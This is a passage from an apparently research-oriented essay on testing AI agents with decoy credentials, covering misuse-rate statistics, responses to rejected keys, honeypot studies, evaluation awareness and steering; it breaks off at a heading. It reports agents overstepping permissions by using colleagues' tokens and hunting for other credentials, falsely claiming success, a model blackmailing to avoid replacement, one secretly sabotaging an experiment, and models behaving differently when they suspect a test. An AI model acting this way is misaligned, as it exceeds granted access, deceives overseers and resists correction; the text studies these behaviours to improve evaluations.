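Even a correlation of 0.05 makes 1,700 runs equivalent to about 405 independent ones and raises the upper bound to 0.74%. Results that are all zero give no information about the correlation because they don't vary. Anthropic could estimate the correlation from the runs without safeguards, where misuse did occur, although the safeguards might change it. Adding new sandboxes would lower the bound more reliably than adding scenarios to the same 26.

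The bound also depends on how many runs reached the decision the evaluator wants to measure. Suppose an agent has no recorded misuse in 1,700 independent runs but found the decoy in only 340 of them. Its misuse rate over all runs is still probably below 0.18%, but the bound for runs in which it found the decoy is 3/340, or about 0.9%. If the scoring method also misses one in five cases of misuse, that bound rises to 1.1%.

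## What agents do when a credential fails, looks like a trap or is monitored

If a service accepts a decoy credential, the evaluator can observe what the agent does with access. If the service rejects it, the evaluator can observe two decisions, first the agent's choice to try the credential without knowing whether it worked, and then what the agent chooses to do once it knows the credential doesn't work.

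In the booking website example, suppose the agent needs to change the customer database, but its own deployment token does not allow this. It tries the administrator token that belongs to its colleague Priya, and the imitation server refuses it. The agent has done the same thing whether or not the token works, but its next step shows whether it accepts the refusal or tries to get around it. Two agents might each try Priya's token in 10% of runs, but after the refusal one nearly always stops and the other starts looking for a different password. An evaluator who ends each run at the first attempt will give both agents the same score.

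### Five responses to a rejected key

After a credential fails, the agent may stop and report the problem. That is better than carrying on, but it is weak evidence of restraint, since the agent stopped only after its attempt had failed. A report such as "The database change needs administrator rights" is true but hides the attempt. If the agent instead writes "I tried Priya's token and the server refused it", Priya learns that her token is exposed and the company learns that its agent overstepped.

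Another agent may send the same request again. One retry after a timeout is ordinary, because the server may have been busy. A retry after a plain refusal is a second attempt at the same unauthorised act, which makes a misunderstanding less likely. Even an innocent retry may need new permission. *NOMOS* (2026), a paper on turning written company policies into automatic checks on agents, describes a customer who confirmed a flight booking. The first attempt failed because of a data-format error, and the automatic check blocked the agent when it silently tried again. The paper treats a retry as a separate act that needs its own authorisation, because the agent may submit something different from what the customer approved.

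Most employers would want an agent to ask for access it lacks, but the agent may ask only because somebody configured it to. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access-control system in which the system prompt determines how an agent handles a refusal. In one mode, the agent asks the user for the missing permission. In another, it keeps retrying while a language model grants new permissions automatically, which the paper calls "not secure at all". An evaluator who tests an agent in either mode will learn more about the configuration than about the model.

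Looking for another credential is the most worrying response, because the agent has just had a reason to reconsider. The evaluator should record how many credentials it tries and whose they are. Other failures can also set off this kind of search, even when no key has been rejected. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It widened its search, collected all of the computer's variables (named settings, which often include passwords) and leaked live passwords. One accident doesn't show how often this happens.

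Finally, the agent may falsely claim that it succeeded, which testers can immediately disprove from the server's log. In training transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to have used tools that had failed, so this could realistically happen, though such a claim may come from confusion rather than deceit. A failing decoy is useful here because the claim would be true if the credential had worked.

An agent's first attempt to use a credential counts, whatever it does next. *ResidualAuth* (2026) tests whether agents respect the withdrawal of a permission. In one example, a program asks the agent to post a message for it after losing the authority to do so, and the agent should refuse. The scoring software records what the agent tried to do separately from what took effect, so an agent that tries to post the message gets no credit when a barrier stops it. The same rule suits decoys, because a dead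 key prevents harm but doesn't make the decision to use it any better.

### Getting enough runs to the second stage

The agent sees the rejection only in runs where it tries the decoy. If an agent tries Priya's token in 2% of 1,000 runs, the evaluator has 20 rejections to study. If the agent then looks for another credential in five of those 20 runs, the estimated rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 47%.

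An evaluator can avoid this problem by making the agent's own credential fail instead. Suppose the company's deployment token has expired and Priya's token works. Every run now starts with a rejection, and the evaluator can see how often the agent then uses Priya's token. The effect of the failure is the difference between this rate and the rate on the same task when the deployment token works. However, this tests an agent that has done nothing wrong yet, which is different from testing how an agent responds when a token it has already borrowed fails.

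The error message also affects the result. Web services commonly return the code 401 when they don't accept a credential and 403 when the holder isn't allowed to do what it asked. After a 401, an agent might reasonably suspect a typing error or an expired key. It has less excuse for trying again after a 403, and less still after a message that the security team has withdrawn the key. An evaluator who compares agents should therefore give them all the same message.

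Sometimes a credential fails because the agent's own software shortened it. *Say Shibboleth* planted three credentials in a log and found that two of four popular agent programs shortened some of them before the model read them. The paper used this shortening to identify the software behind an attack. In a decoy test, it could spoil the result, because a model that copies a shortened token will get a rejection the evaluator didn't plan. The service log should show whether the agent presented the whole value.

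### A planted key that always fails

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) compared a working stray key with a planted one that fails. The agents had to export records from an invented online service. In 20 sessions, a debugging page displayed a real key. In another 20, the page displayed a planted key, and if an agent used it, the server cut that agent off for 15 minutes. In the final 20, there was no such page. The agents ran on a version of Qwen with about four billion parameters, very small by current standards.

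All 20 agents that could find the real key exported the records. When the key was planted, 19 of 20 used it, and none exported anything. Agents used the two keys at almost the same rate, as one would expect, because nothing distinguished the keys before an agent tried them. These rates don't measure restraint, because the agents were playing attackers and their instructions told them where to look.

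The comparison fails at the second stage because the server, after rejecting the planted key, refused every later request from the same agent, even one with a valid key. An agent that stopped using the planted key and found a legitimate way to finish would therefore have failed too. For a clean comparison, the server would have to reject only the planted key, answer other requests normally, and record what each agent did next.

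Ghifiardi reports that in the one session where the server did not cut the agent off, the agent presented a credential the server didn't recognise, got a 401, and spent its remaining turns requesting a page that didn't exist. In a later trial with several agents working at once, the server cut off three of them. Those three sent 58 more requests, all of which failed, and some tried the planted key again minutes later. This could be persistence, but it could equally be a small model failing to understand what a refusal means. A more capable model might give up sooner, or it might try more inventive approaches.

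Ghifiardi's trials also included agents assigned the role of ordinary customers of the service. One had the correct key in its instructions but opened the debugging page, used the key it found there instead, and lost its access. In another trial, with a different model, the customer agent saw the planted key and left it alone. Each outcome occurred only once, so these trials can't show how often either happens. The first agent had no blocked task, no deadline and no need for a second key, so some uses of a decoy may reflect confusion about which key to use rather than temptation. An evaluator can test for this by checking whether the agent uses the decoy even when its own key works.

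### Flagging a trap and taking it anyway

An agent may suspect a credential before trying it. Prinos, Brush and Denton studied such suspicions at Horizon3.ai, a company that sells security testing, and summarised the work in a 2026 white paper, *Hacking the Hackers*. They asked 21 models from ten providers to act as attackers and showed each one 174 samples of what an intruder might see, such as lists of files and replies from web servers. The models marked the lines they would attack and the lines they thought were traps. An earlier study had given 47 people the same kind of exercise.

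When models flagged a trap in their reasoning, they still marked it for attack 73.4% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of its reasoning and took 73% of the traps, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned them in 10% of its reasoning and took 68%.

The researchers in Horizon3's exercise had told the models to attack, so a model that took a decoy made an error of judgement but did not disobey. Its mistake was to attack something worthless that would expose it. By contrast, an agent that uses Priya's token exceeds its permissions whether or not the token is real.

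Horizon3 also found no sign that models which recognised traps more often were better at avoiding them. The rank correlation between how often a model recognised traps and how often it took them was 0.08, on a scale from −1 to 1 (p = 0.73, meaning a correlation at least this strong would occur about three times in four if the two were unrelated). With only 21 models, the estimate is imprecise, and the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.50. This comparison is between models, so suspecting a trap could still affect whether an individual model takes it.

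The other figures are consistent with some effect. Across all encounters, the models took 78.5% of the traps. If they voiced a suspicion in half of the encounters and took the trap in 73.4% of those, they must have taken it in about 84% of the rest. The rate would then be about ten percentage points lower when they voiced a suspicion.

It is also unclear how often the models knowingly walked into a trap. In one of the quoted examples, Kimi K2.5 identified two lines as classic canaries, then attacked a third without recognizing that it was also a trap. Claude Opus 4.7 is a better example of a model acting despite its suspicions. It noticed that a server reported an absurdly old software version, wrote that this might be a honeypot, and decided to probe it anyway. If the 73.4% includes many cases like Kimi's, it overstates how often models acted against their own suspicions.

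The comparison with people needs similar care.

| Share marked for attack | 21 models | 47 people |
|---|---|---|
| Traps | 78.5% | 37% |
| Real weaknesses | 77.6% | 44% |

The models fell for more than twice as many traps as the people did, but they also found far more of the real weaknesses. The models marked traps and real weaknesses at almost the same rate, and the people were only slightly better at telling the two apart. Much of the difference may therefore be that the models were more likely to mark any given item.

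The models also faced no penalty for marking a suspicious line during the exercise. hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered in a single turn, with one fixed prompt and no tools or memory. No alarm went off and no defender responded, so a model could reasonably mark a line it thought was probably a trap but possibly valuable. In a real intrusion, the same guess might end the attack.

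In the study, the models took credentials and keys that were obvious bait 83 to 100% of the time, so when a model has an attacker's instructions, its use of a decoy is poor evidence that it found the decoy convincing.

### What a warning changes

Agents with working tools also trigger decoys when nobody has warned them. In *Perry* (2025), an attacker running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 90% of its commands on decoys. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, later tested ten newer models in a cloud account it had built for attack experiments. According to *Webinar* (Brucato, 2026), the study covered 951 runs, and the agents took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator privileges. In 95.9% of the runs that ended in a compromise, a decoy alerted the defenders before the agent's first critical action, by a median of eight minutes.

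Tracebit also told some agents that deception might be present, before they had found anything specific. Full compromise fell from 20% of runs to 3%, according to its *How do I detect an AI agent or MCP client connecting somewhere* (2026). Tracebit has a stake in the result, and when it announced the research, it called attacking agents "an existential threat to a company like Tracebit".

Those percentages count compromised accounts, not decoys touched. The warned agents may have become better at spotting decoys, or they may have done less of everything. A similar experiment with people supports the second explanation. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) summarises a study of 130 professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Those told that deception might be present made less progress and put in more effort, even when they couldn't reliably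 tell which assets were decoys.

A warning can deter agents even when there is no decoy to recognise. For *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), Tracebit planted a fake security report that described real targets as canaries. Four of the models reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report and in 2 of 40 with it. Some agents believed the report and stopped early, leaving real weaknesses untouched.

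Tracebit's results appear to conflict with Horizon3's. hrbrmstr reports that the Horizon3 researchers noticed the conflict and called for further work on it. One difference that may help explain it is that Horizon3 observed suspicions that models formed on their own, while Tracebit gave models a warning. A model may give more weight to a warning than to its own passing guess.

The agents may also have had different incentives to hold back. Tracebit's follow-up study, *Context Bombs* (2026), told agents to act as red-teamers and to be stealthy where possible. If the agents in the earlier study had similar instructions, holding back made sense after the warning, since an obvious route might give them away. A model in Horizon3's exercise gained nothing by holding back.

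OpenAI expects decoys to work on attackers in much the same way. In remarks at the Black Hat security conference, quoted in a Tracebit newsletter, the company said that honeytokens make an agent unsure whether a credential it has found is usable or will set off an alert. This uncertainty slows the agent down, which helps defenders, but it also makes an unused key harder for evaluators to interpret.

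### Clues and recognition

An agent can be told how to recognise decoys, not just warned that they exist. Cordeiro and colleagues tested the effect of such instructions using their own attacking agent and several widely used open-source honeypots. One prompt left the agent to interpret what it found. The other explained the known signs of these honeypots and gave a rule for classifying them. Everything else was the same. Across three models, eleven network set-ups and 1,544 reports, the agent correctly identified 19% of the honeypots with the first prompt and 97% with the second. With the second prompt, it mistook the real service for a honeypot 0.7% of the time.

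Signs of deception turned up about equally often under both prompts. The agents without the clues had usually seen these signs but hadn't recognized them as deception. Horizon3 describes a different failure, in which models said they suspected deception and then attacked.

The 97% result applies to familiar products. The clues in the second prompt came from published research on specific honeypots, so they nearly gave the agent the answers and would help little against a credential that an evaluator had written for one test. The list of clues also warned the agent that honeypots might be present. The agents in Honeyval had a warning but no list, and they still recognised most crude honeypots, so the warning alone might account for much of the rise in *Rouxii*. A third prompt, with the warning but not the clues, would show how much.

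One way to find out why an agent passed up a decoy credential is to give it a second credential that it clearly has permission to use. If the agent uses the second credential but not the decoy, it is distinguishing between them, either by who owns them or by how they look. If it avoids both, it has probably become wary of credentials in general.

The other way to find out whether an agent suspected a trap is to ask it. *Say Shibboleth* kept the agent's context after each attack and asked the agent, in the voice of its human operator, whether it thought the target was a honeypot and why it had acted as it did. The paper used the answers to improve its decoys, and even unreliable answers can help with that. They are weaker as evidence about motives, because the question itself suggests a honeypot and an agent may agree that it was suspicious all along. An evaluator could check for this by asking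 the same question in runs with no decoy and counting how many agents report a suspicion they had no grounds for.

### Rules, warnings and monitoring

A rule, a warning or a statement about monitoring can each lead an agent to leave a decoy alone. In the booking website example, a rule such as "Use only the deployment token" sets out what the agent may do. A warning such as "Some credentials on this system are decoys" means that a token may be worthless or dangerous to use, but leaves open whether the agent may use a real one. A statement such as "The security team reviews every use of a credential" means that someone will probably find out if the agent uses one.

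An agent that uses Priya's token because it misread its permissions should respond mainly to the rule. One that knows it lacks permission but wants to finish the job may ignore the rule and respond to the other two. A large effect from announced monitoring is worrying, because the agent's restraint may depend on the chance of being caught. The same agent might misuse credentials when it thinks nobody is looking, the kind of behaviour that concerned the UK AI Security Institute when it tested Opus 4.6.

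Existing tests seldom separate the three notices. An agent could infer from Siren's rules or its reporting tool that somebody checks. Tracebit's warning was about decoys, which are useful only if someone watches them, so the agents may have concluded that they were being watched. PropensityBench, by contrast, used messages suggesting that oversight was weakening. Those messages also urged the agent to finish its task, so the effect of oversight is hard to separate from the effect of the urging.

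*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tests whether agents obey a rule, but its design could also isolate the effect of monitoring. The agent gets working credentials and a harmless job, checking how much disk space is free on a server. When it logs in, the server displays a notice that refuses access to agents, and the evaluator sees whether the agent stops or carries on. The control runs differ only in that the software hides the notice. In other runs, the system prompt includes a claim that the server's owner has authorised the check. The researchers learned from a pilot that they should judge whether an agent had stopped by what it was trying to do, not by how many commands it ran.

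To test monitoring, an evaluator could replace the refusal with a sentence saying that staff review what happens during each login. Any mention of the security team might remind the agent that security matters and so act as an unwritten rule, so some control runs should announce monitoring unrelated to credentials, such as a record of how much memory each program uses. If use of Priya's token falls only when the agent is told that staff review logins, the chance of discovery is the most likely explanation. If it falls by the same amount in both cases, the agent is probably responding to the official tone.

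A statement about monitoring also has to be true, or at least believable. Companies don't usually tell their staff that nobody is watching, so an agent told this may suspect a test. Not mentioning monitoring is the better baseline.

Such an experiment needs an agent that misuses the decoy fairly often. If monitoring halves the rate from 10% to 5%, an evaluator needs about 435 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. If the rate falls from 2% to 1%, the evaluator needs about 2,300 runs of each. The recent Claude models misused Siren's decoys in under 2% of scenarios, so running all 1,700 scenarios once with an announcement of monitoring and once without would probably miss a halving. Access outside the sandbox would be easier to study because it was much more common in the same models. However, a model that reaches outside the sandbox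 less often when it is told it is monitored may still treat the credentials it finds in the same way.

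## When the agent recognises the test

An agent can recognise a decoy without concluding that it is being tested, because real companies plant decoys too. An agent that finds Priya's token in the booking website example might suspect that the company's security staff planted the token to catch intruders, or that the company doesn't exist and somebody is testing the agent.

An agent that suspects the security staff planted the token still believes that the website and its customers are real, and it would probably treat a similar token the same way in a real office. The test may understate how readily it would use a genuine stray key, but the rest of its behaviour is informative. Only an agent that thinks the whole situation is staged shows evaluation awareness, and it may behave differently throughout the task.

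Transcript reviewers should therefore record an agent's suspicion about a key ("This looks like a canary token") separately from its suspicion about the whole environment ("I am probably in a test environment"). The agent that Cordeiro and colleagues tested identified common honeypots from a list of clues by recognising security products, and it did not need to suspect an evaluation to do so.

### What gives a test away

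An agent may recognise a decoy because it is too convenient. In a real company, an agent that lacks a database permission might find several old passwords, most of them useless, whereas in a test it finds one token in the next folder with exactly the permission it needs. Anthropic admitted to a similar fault in its 2025 blackmail experiments, where the prompts put many important facts right next to each other. Its admission mentioned Chekhov's gun, the playwright's rule that a gun on the wall in the first act has to go off later. An agent that has learned from a great many stories may likewise assume that Priya's token is there to be used.

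An agent may also recognise a test because the environment has too little history. Real folders fill up with abandoned drafts, and a real record of code changes includes typos, arguments and work that someone later undid. An evaluator who invents a company in an afternoon may leave only one entry in that record and create an employee who has never written about anything except her access token. A sealed sandbox can also give the test away, because every outside address may time out and no colleague may ever reply.

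Each clue has an innocent explanation, since companies do block internet access and colleagues do go on holiday, but several clues together can be strong evidence of a test. Suppose three independent clues are each three times as common in tests as in real work. An agent that initially saw a 10% chance of a test, or odds of 1 to 9, should multiply those odds by 27. The odds become 3 to 1, which is a 75% chance.

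An agent's instructions may affect whether it recognises a test more than its surroundings do. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (2026), Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini models on coding tasks in Google's own software. The models seldom showed evaluation awareness, and when they did, it was usually because the prompt encouraged them to pursue goals or think about their situation.

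An agent can also recognise the tester. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes an agent that used the nature of its deployment and its knowledge of the institute's work to infer that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. The institute doubts that removing as much detail as possible from the test environment would solve the problem. A bare computer is unusual, so the agent would still have a clue.

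### Conflicting evidence on behaviour

The best-known evidence that models behave better when they suspect a test comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025). Claude Opus 4 played an agent that handled a fictional company's email. It learned from the messages that an executive was about to replace it with another model and was having an affair. The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to avoid replacement.

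In one version of its blackmail scenario, "Agentic Misalignment" added a notice to the system prompt telling the model to decide whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before going on. Over 500 runs, Claude Opus 4 said it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and in a real deployment 21.4% of the time. It gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed the fictional executive in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called an evaluation.

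The notice seems to have had a large effect. Without it, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% of runs when it faced only the threat of replacement, and in 96% when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. With the notice, the overall rate must have been between 16% and 30%, depending on what happened in the runs without a verdict. Anthropic suggests that the model normally assumes its situation is real and doesn't consider the question unless someone raises it. But even in the runs it called real, it blackmailed less often than it did without the notice. Having to consider the question may have made it more careful, or it may have had doubts that it didn't express.

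The other experiments that O'Rahilly mentioned to Wired suggested the opposite, that Claude respects limits better when it takes a situation to be real. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* calls this result unexpected. Anthropic reported something similar after its models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. It built a simulated copy of the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 and ran Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in it. They took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, and only after stating that their environment was simulated.

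The models were right about that, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems. It would also help to know how often the models made the same statement in runs where they did no harm. If they made it in nearly every run, the statement would not be evidence that the belief affected their behaviour.

Results from other models are mixed. In *AutoHoney*, which planted honeypots in production software, evaluation awareness usually reduced scheming, but some models took the honeypot despite recognising the test. Google DeepMind's post *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* gives a possible reason. Suspicion usually made Gemini safer, but Gemini sometimes misbehaved because it concluded that the scenario was testing its ability to deceive and that it ought to pass. It also tended to play the part of the misaligned AI when a scenario looked fictional.

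Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave twelve models a scenario in which an AI research agent had objected to an experiment and lost the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It suggested in 12 runs that the scenario might be an evaluation, more often than any other model. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it raised this suspicion (58%) and 4 of the 8 where it didn't (50%). With so few runs, the true rate of sabotage when it raised the suspicion could plausibly be anywhere from 36 percentage points lower to 53 points higher than when it didn't.

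In this scenario, the model that most often suspected a test behaved worst, whereas in Siren the models that did so behaved best. Comparing models can't show how suspecting a test affects behaviour, because models differ in so many other ways.

The results conflict less if an agent's behaviour depends on what it thinks the evaluators are testing. If it thinks they want to see whether it respects boundaries, it has a good reason to leave Priya's token alone. If it thinks they are testing its skill at deploying software, it may treat the token as something it is meant to find and use. The blackmail scenario looks like a test of ethics, while a hacking exercise looks like a test of skill, in which harm to invented targets may not seem to matter. Evaluators could check this by recording whether the agent suspected a test and what it thought the test was measuring.

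### Correcting the misuse rate

If suspicion changes an agent's behaviour, its observed misuse rate is an average of two rates:

*r = a × r(aware) + (1 − a) × r(unaware)*

Here *r* is the observed rate and *a* is the share of runs in which the agent is aware of the test. The other two terms are its misuse rates when it is aware and when it isn't. Solving for the last one gives

*r(unaware) = (r − a × r(aware)) / (1 − a)*

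Clubic reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised the possibility of a test in 67% of Siren's scenarios. Suppose it misused the decoy in 1% of all scenarios, which is within the range for the recent models. If it never misused the decoy when it raised that possibility, all the misuse happened in the other 33% of scenarios, and the misuse rate in those was 1% / 0.33, or about 3%.

That is the highest value these figures allow. The unaware rate is 1% if the agent misused the decoy equally often whether or not it suspected a test, and zero if all the misuse happened in runs where it did. The upper limit also depends heavily on *a*, as the table shows for an observed rate of 1%.

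| Runs in which the agent is aware | Highest possible misuse rate in the other runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 43% | 1.8% |
| 67% | 3% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 95% | 20% |

The same calculation helps with a question that Siren left open, whether the recent models misused decoys less only because they suspected tests more. The least favourable figures for those models are a misuse rate of 1.6% and suspicion in 67% of scenarios. Their misuse rate when they expressed no suspicion was therefore at most 4.8%, less than a fifth of the 25.8% that Mythos 5 recorded overall. For greater caution under test to explain the whole difference, the recent models would have to be aware of the test in about 94% of scenarios and misuse no decoys in those scenarios. The suspicion they expressed is too infrequent to explain the drop, but test awareness could still explain it if they often suspected a test without mentioning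 it.

An operator wants to know the rate in real use, where an agent may also suspect a test, wrongly. Call the share of real tasks in which it does so *b*. If the aware and unaware rates are the same in both settings, then

*test rate − real-use rate = (a − b) × (r(aware) − r(unaware))*

If *a* is 67%, *b* is 7%, the aware rate is zero and the unaware rate is 3%, the overall rate is 1% in the test and 2.8% in real use. The gap disappears if the agent is equally suspicious in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't change its behaviour. More realistic tests bring *a* closer to *b*, and training a model to behave consistently brings the aware and unaware rates closer together.

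### Why stated suspicion is a poor measure

The 67% is the share of runs in which Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the possibility of a test, so *a* could be higher or lower. A model may mention the possibility and dismiss it, or recognise a test and not mention it. Lynch and colleagues took their main examples from runs in which the model didn't express this suspicion, but they consider this far from enough to rule out subtler kinds of awareness. A model's written reasoning also does not always accurately describe how it reached its answer.

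The result also depends on how researchers ask. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, researchers from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme and Apollo Research found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95, where 1 is perfect, at telling tests from real tasks in agentic scenarios. This score measures capability, and a model that can tell the difference when asked may not think about it while repairing a website.

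UK AISI used a more demanding comparison, showing a model one transcript from an evaluation and one from real use and asking it to pick the evaluation. This gave much higher figures than Google DeepMind's method of counting unprompted remarks. A reply under *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* calls such figures a potentially loose upper bound, because telling a model that one of two transcripts is a test makes the test much easier to spot. The reply adds that Claude models, which UK AISI tested, are more aware of evaluations than Gemini models. Unprompted remarks and paired comparisons may give rough lower and upper estimates of *a*, but they can be far apart.

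Even an accurate count of suspicious runs would not show the effect of suspicion, because these runs differ from the others in other ways. In a decoy test, finding the decoy may be what makes the agent suspicious. Consider 1,000 invented runs:

| | Runs | Misuse | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the decoy, voiced suspicion | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Found the decoy, no suspicion | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Never found the decoy, no suspicion | 500 | 0 | 0% |

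Among runs in which the agent found the decoy, misuse was half as common when the agent voiced suspicion. But comparing all 400 suspicious runs with all 600 others gives misuse rates of 2% and 0.7%, so suspicion appears to triple misuse. An evaluator should compare only runs in which the agent found the decoy. Even then, the suspicious runs would differ from the others in other ways. An agent that reasons at length has more chances to mention a test and to think about whose token it is, so suspicion and restraint could go together without one causing the other.

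An agent might also decide to use the token and then excuse the decision by telling itself that the environment is simulated. The order of the sentences in a transcript can't rule this out, since the agent may have been leaning towards using the token before it wrote anything.

A better experiment would randomly choose some runs in which to try to change the agent's belief about whether the situation is real, so that the two groups should otherwise be alike. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests inserting a thought such as "Wait, this looks like the real world" into the model's reasoning and seeing whether this stops an attack. The thought might still work as a reminder to be careful, so some runs should get an equally cautious remark that doesn't mention whether the situation is real.

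The post also argues, more broadly, that no reliable science can yet determine what a model believes at a given moment, or even what it means for a language model to believe something. It criticises Anthropic for speaking confidently about Claude's beliefs. The correction formula has the same weakness because it treats awareness as a yes-or-no state, when an agent may be 30% suspicious at the start of a task and 80% by the end.

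### Making the test more like real work

The most direct way to lower *a* is to use a real workplace. Krakovna and colleagues put no flaws into Google's code for their tests, because the task itself provided the opportunity to misbehave. In one task, the model reviews a series of changes that includes an upgrade to the system that detects scheming. A scheming model might find an excuse to reverse the upgrade. The Gemini models schemed in these tasks only when the researchers added prompts that encouraged agency or gave them a hidden goal.

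This method is harder to apply to decoy credentials because somebody has to plant the decoy. If an evaluator puts Priya's token in a real repository, the surroundings are genuine, but the agent can compare the token with the genuine ones around it. The method is available mainly to companies testing agents on their own software. UK AISI had to modify outside code to resemble Anthropic's, and the commenter under the Google DeepMind post expects that this made the evaluation easier to recognise. *AutoHoney* also found that using real code does not remove suspicion altogether.

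Scenarios can also come from records of real use. For example, to reconstruct the case in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a misplaced GitHub token, an evaluator could take the original request and files, change the names, and replace the token with a decoy. The scenario would keep the irrelevant files and half-finished work, so the decoy would stand out less. But a record covers only what the first agent looked at. If the new agent opens a different folder, the evaluator has to invent the contents. A newer model may also know about the incident from Anthropic's published account.

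A judge model can check the scenario before the test, as Siren's judges did when they threw out unrealistic messages. UK AISI's paired comparison can serve as this check. If a judge picks the evaluation only half the time, the scenario passes the test that Bowen and colleagues set for decoy documents. If it picks the evaluation 90% of the time, the evaluator can ask which details it relied on and change them. But rewriting the scenario until the judge is satisfied shows only that it fools the judge, and the model under test may notice more. A strict judge may also reject odd but real situations, such as an agent posting to a company's public Slack channel from its user's account.

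Google DeepMind also used an agent to find the wording behind a result. In one scenario, Gemini was summarising a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it, and it sabotaged the work in 6.2% of runs. The investigating agent found that removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut this to 0.2%. Removing a description of Gemini as "a powerful agentic AI" in a "sandboxed environment" reduced the rate further. Gemini sabotaged the work less often when the wording was less theatrical, so removing signs of a test doesn't always uncover worse behaviour.

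The original sabotage may have been a product of the prompt, and the 6.2% rate is a poor forecast for ordinary spreadsheets. The result still matters because somebody will eventually write a dramatic system prompt. A reply to a comment on the post makes a similar point, arguing that a model this sensitive to a few phrases is effectively misaligned, since people will never manage to avoid every such phrase.

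### Suppressing the idea of a test

Evaluators can also alter the model instead of the scenario. They compare the model's internal activity on text about tests with its activity on other text, and treat the difference as the model's representation of being tested. They then subtract that difference from the model's activity while it runs, a technique called steering.

When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being tested, the model behaved worse in some audits, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on LessWrong. It mainly cooperated more with harmful system prompts and other misuse, while most other results changed little. The model may be less careful when it doesn't suspect a test, in which case the ordinary audits made it look too safe. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model notices that something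 is wrong with the request. Removing the suspicion would then also remove some of the model's judgement, making it behave worse than it ever does in normal use.

According to the commentary, this shouldn't be hard to check. One could, for example, apply the same steering to recorded misuse attempts by real users that the unaltered model had refused without mentioning a test. If the steered model cooperated with those too, that would support the second reading.

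Steering made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often but had little effect on its unspoken awareness of them, although the size of that effect depends on how one counts. An evaluator who reads only the transcripts could therefore badly underestimate how high the misuse rate might be in runs where the model is unaware of the test. Suppose a model is aware of the test in 67% of runs and says so every time. After steering, it is still aware in 67% of runs but mentions the test in only 10%. If the observed misuse rate across all runs is 1%, the evaluator will put the rate in unaware runs at no more than 1.1%, when it could be 3%.

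### Deception and trust

A decoy test works only if the agent believes something false, so making the test more realistic also makes it more deceptive. Critics say repeated deception will teach models to distrust their situation. An agent doesn't normally remember one test when it starts the next, but later models can learn about tests from published research, and developers sometimes train models on test scenarios. UK AISI's agent already knew enough about the institute to guess where it was.

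A model that learns that stray keys and urgent messages are usually staged may assume the same when it works in a real company. This does little damage if suspicion makes the model careful, but it is dangerous if the model becomes less careful when it thinks nothing is real. For example, after Anthropic mistakenly told Claude that it was in a simulation, Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise. Distrust could also make a model harder to help or correct. A history of invented colleagues could also make it harder for Anthropic to convince an agent that a reporting tool reaches somebody who will act.

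Anthropic partly addresses this problem in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. In a passage that Lynch and colleagues quote, Anthropic asks for "behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". If a model did this perfectly, it would misbehave equally often whether or not it recognised the test, so the results would be accurate even if it recognised the test every time. Evaluators would then have much less reason to deceive it.

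But evaluators can't assume that a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. That is one of the things they need to measure, and measuring it requires some tests that the model doesn't suspect. The reply also does little to address the problem of trust, since a model can behave consistently and still have good reason to doubt what its developer tells it.

A stronger defence of decoy tests is that leaving a working administrator password in front of an untested agent would be worse, because it would put a real company at risk. That justifies some deception, but not every kind. Evaluators can plant a decoy token without assuring the agent that the situation is real, and give that assurance only when it is true.

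They could also tell agents, both in tests and in real use, that some tasks are tests, without saying which. Many employers do the same when they warn staff to expect fake phishing emails. This would probably make agents more suspicious in both settings, but the error in the test depends on the difference between *a* and *b*, so the notice need not make the result less accurate. It would suit a model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test, but it would encourage a model that treats tests as games to treat real work the same way.

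## Keeping a decoy test from harming real systems

A decoy test is meant to avoid giving an untested agent a working password, but it can still do harm. In the booking website example, Priya's token might work, because the evaluator copied a real one or because an administrator later gave its account more access. The invented company might share a name with a real one, so the agent might contact the real company's servers. The sandbox might still be connected to the internet. The agent might find a real credential that nobody planted, such as the API key used to pay for its own language model. And if the agent creates an account or publishes a file outside the test, strangers and later agents may use it.

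All five problems occurred in incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI disclosed in the summer of 2026. The incidents happened during tests of cyber capability, in which the evaluators had told the agents to hack something and the developers' safeguards against hacking were reduced or switched off. The rates of harm don't apply to decoy tests, where an agent might be told only to deploy a website. But the same set-up mistakes can also happen in decoy tests, because they too depend on sandboxes, invented organisations and planted secrets.

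### Anthropic: an exercise with an open connection

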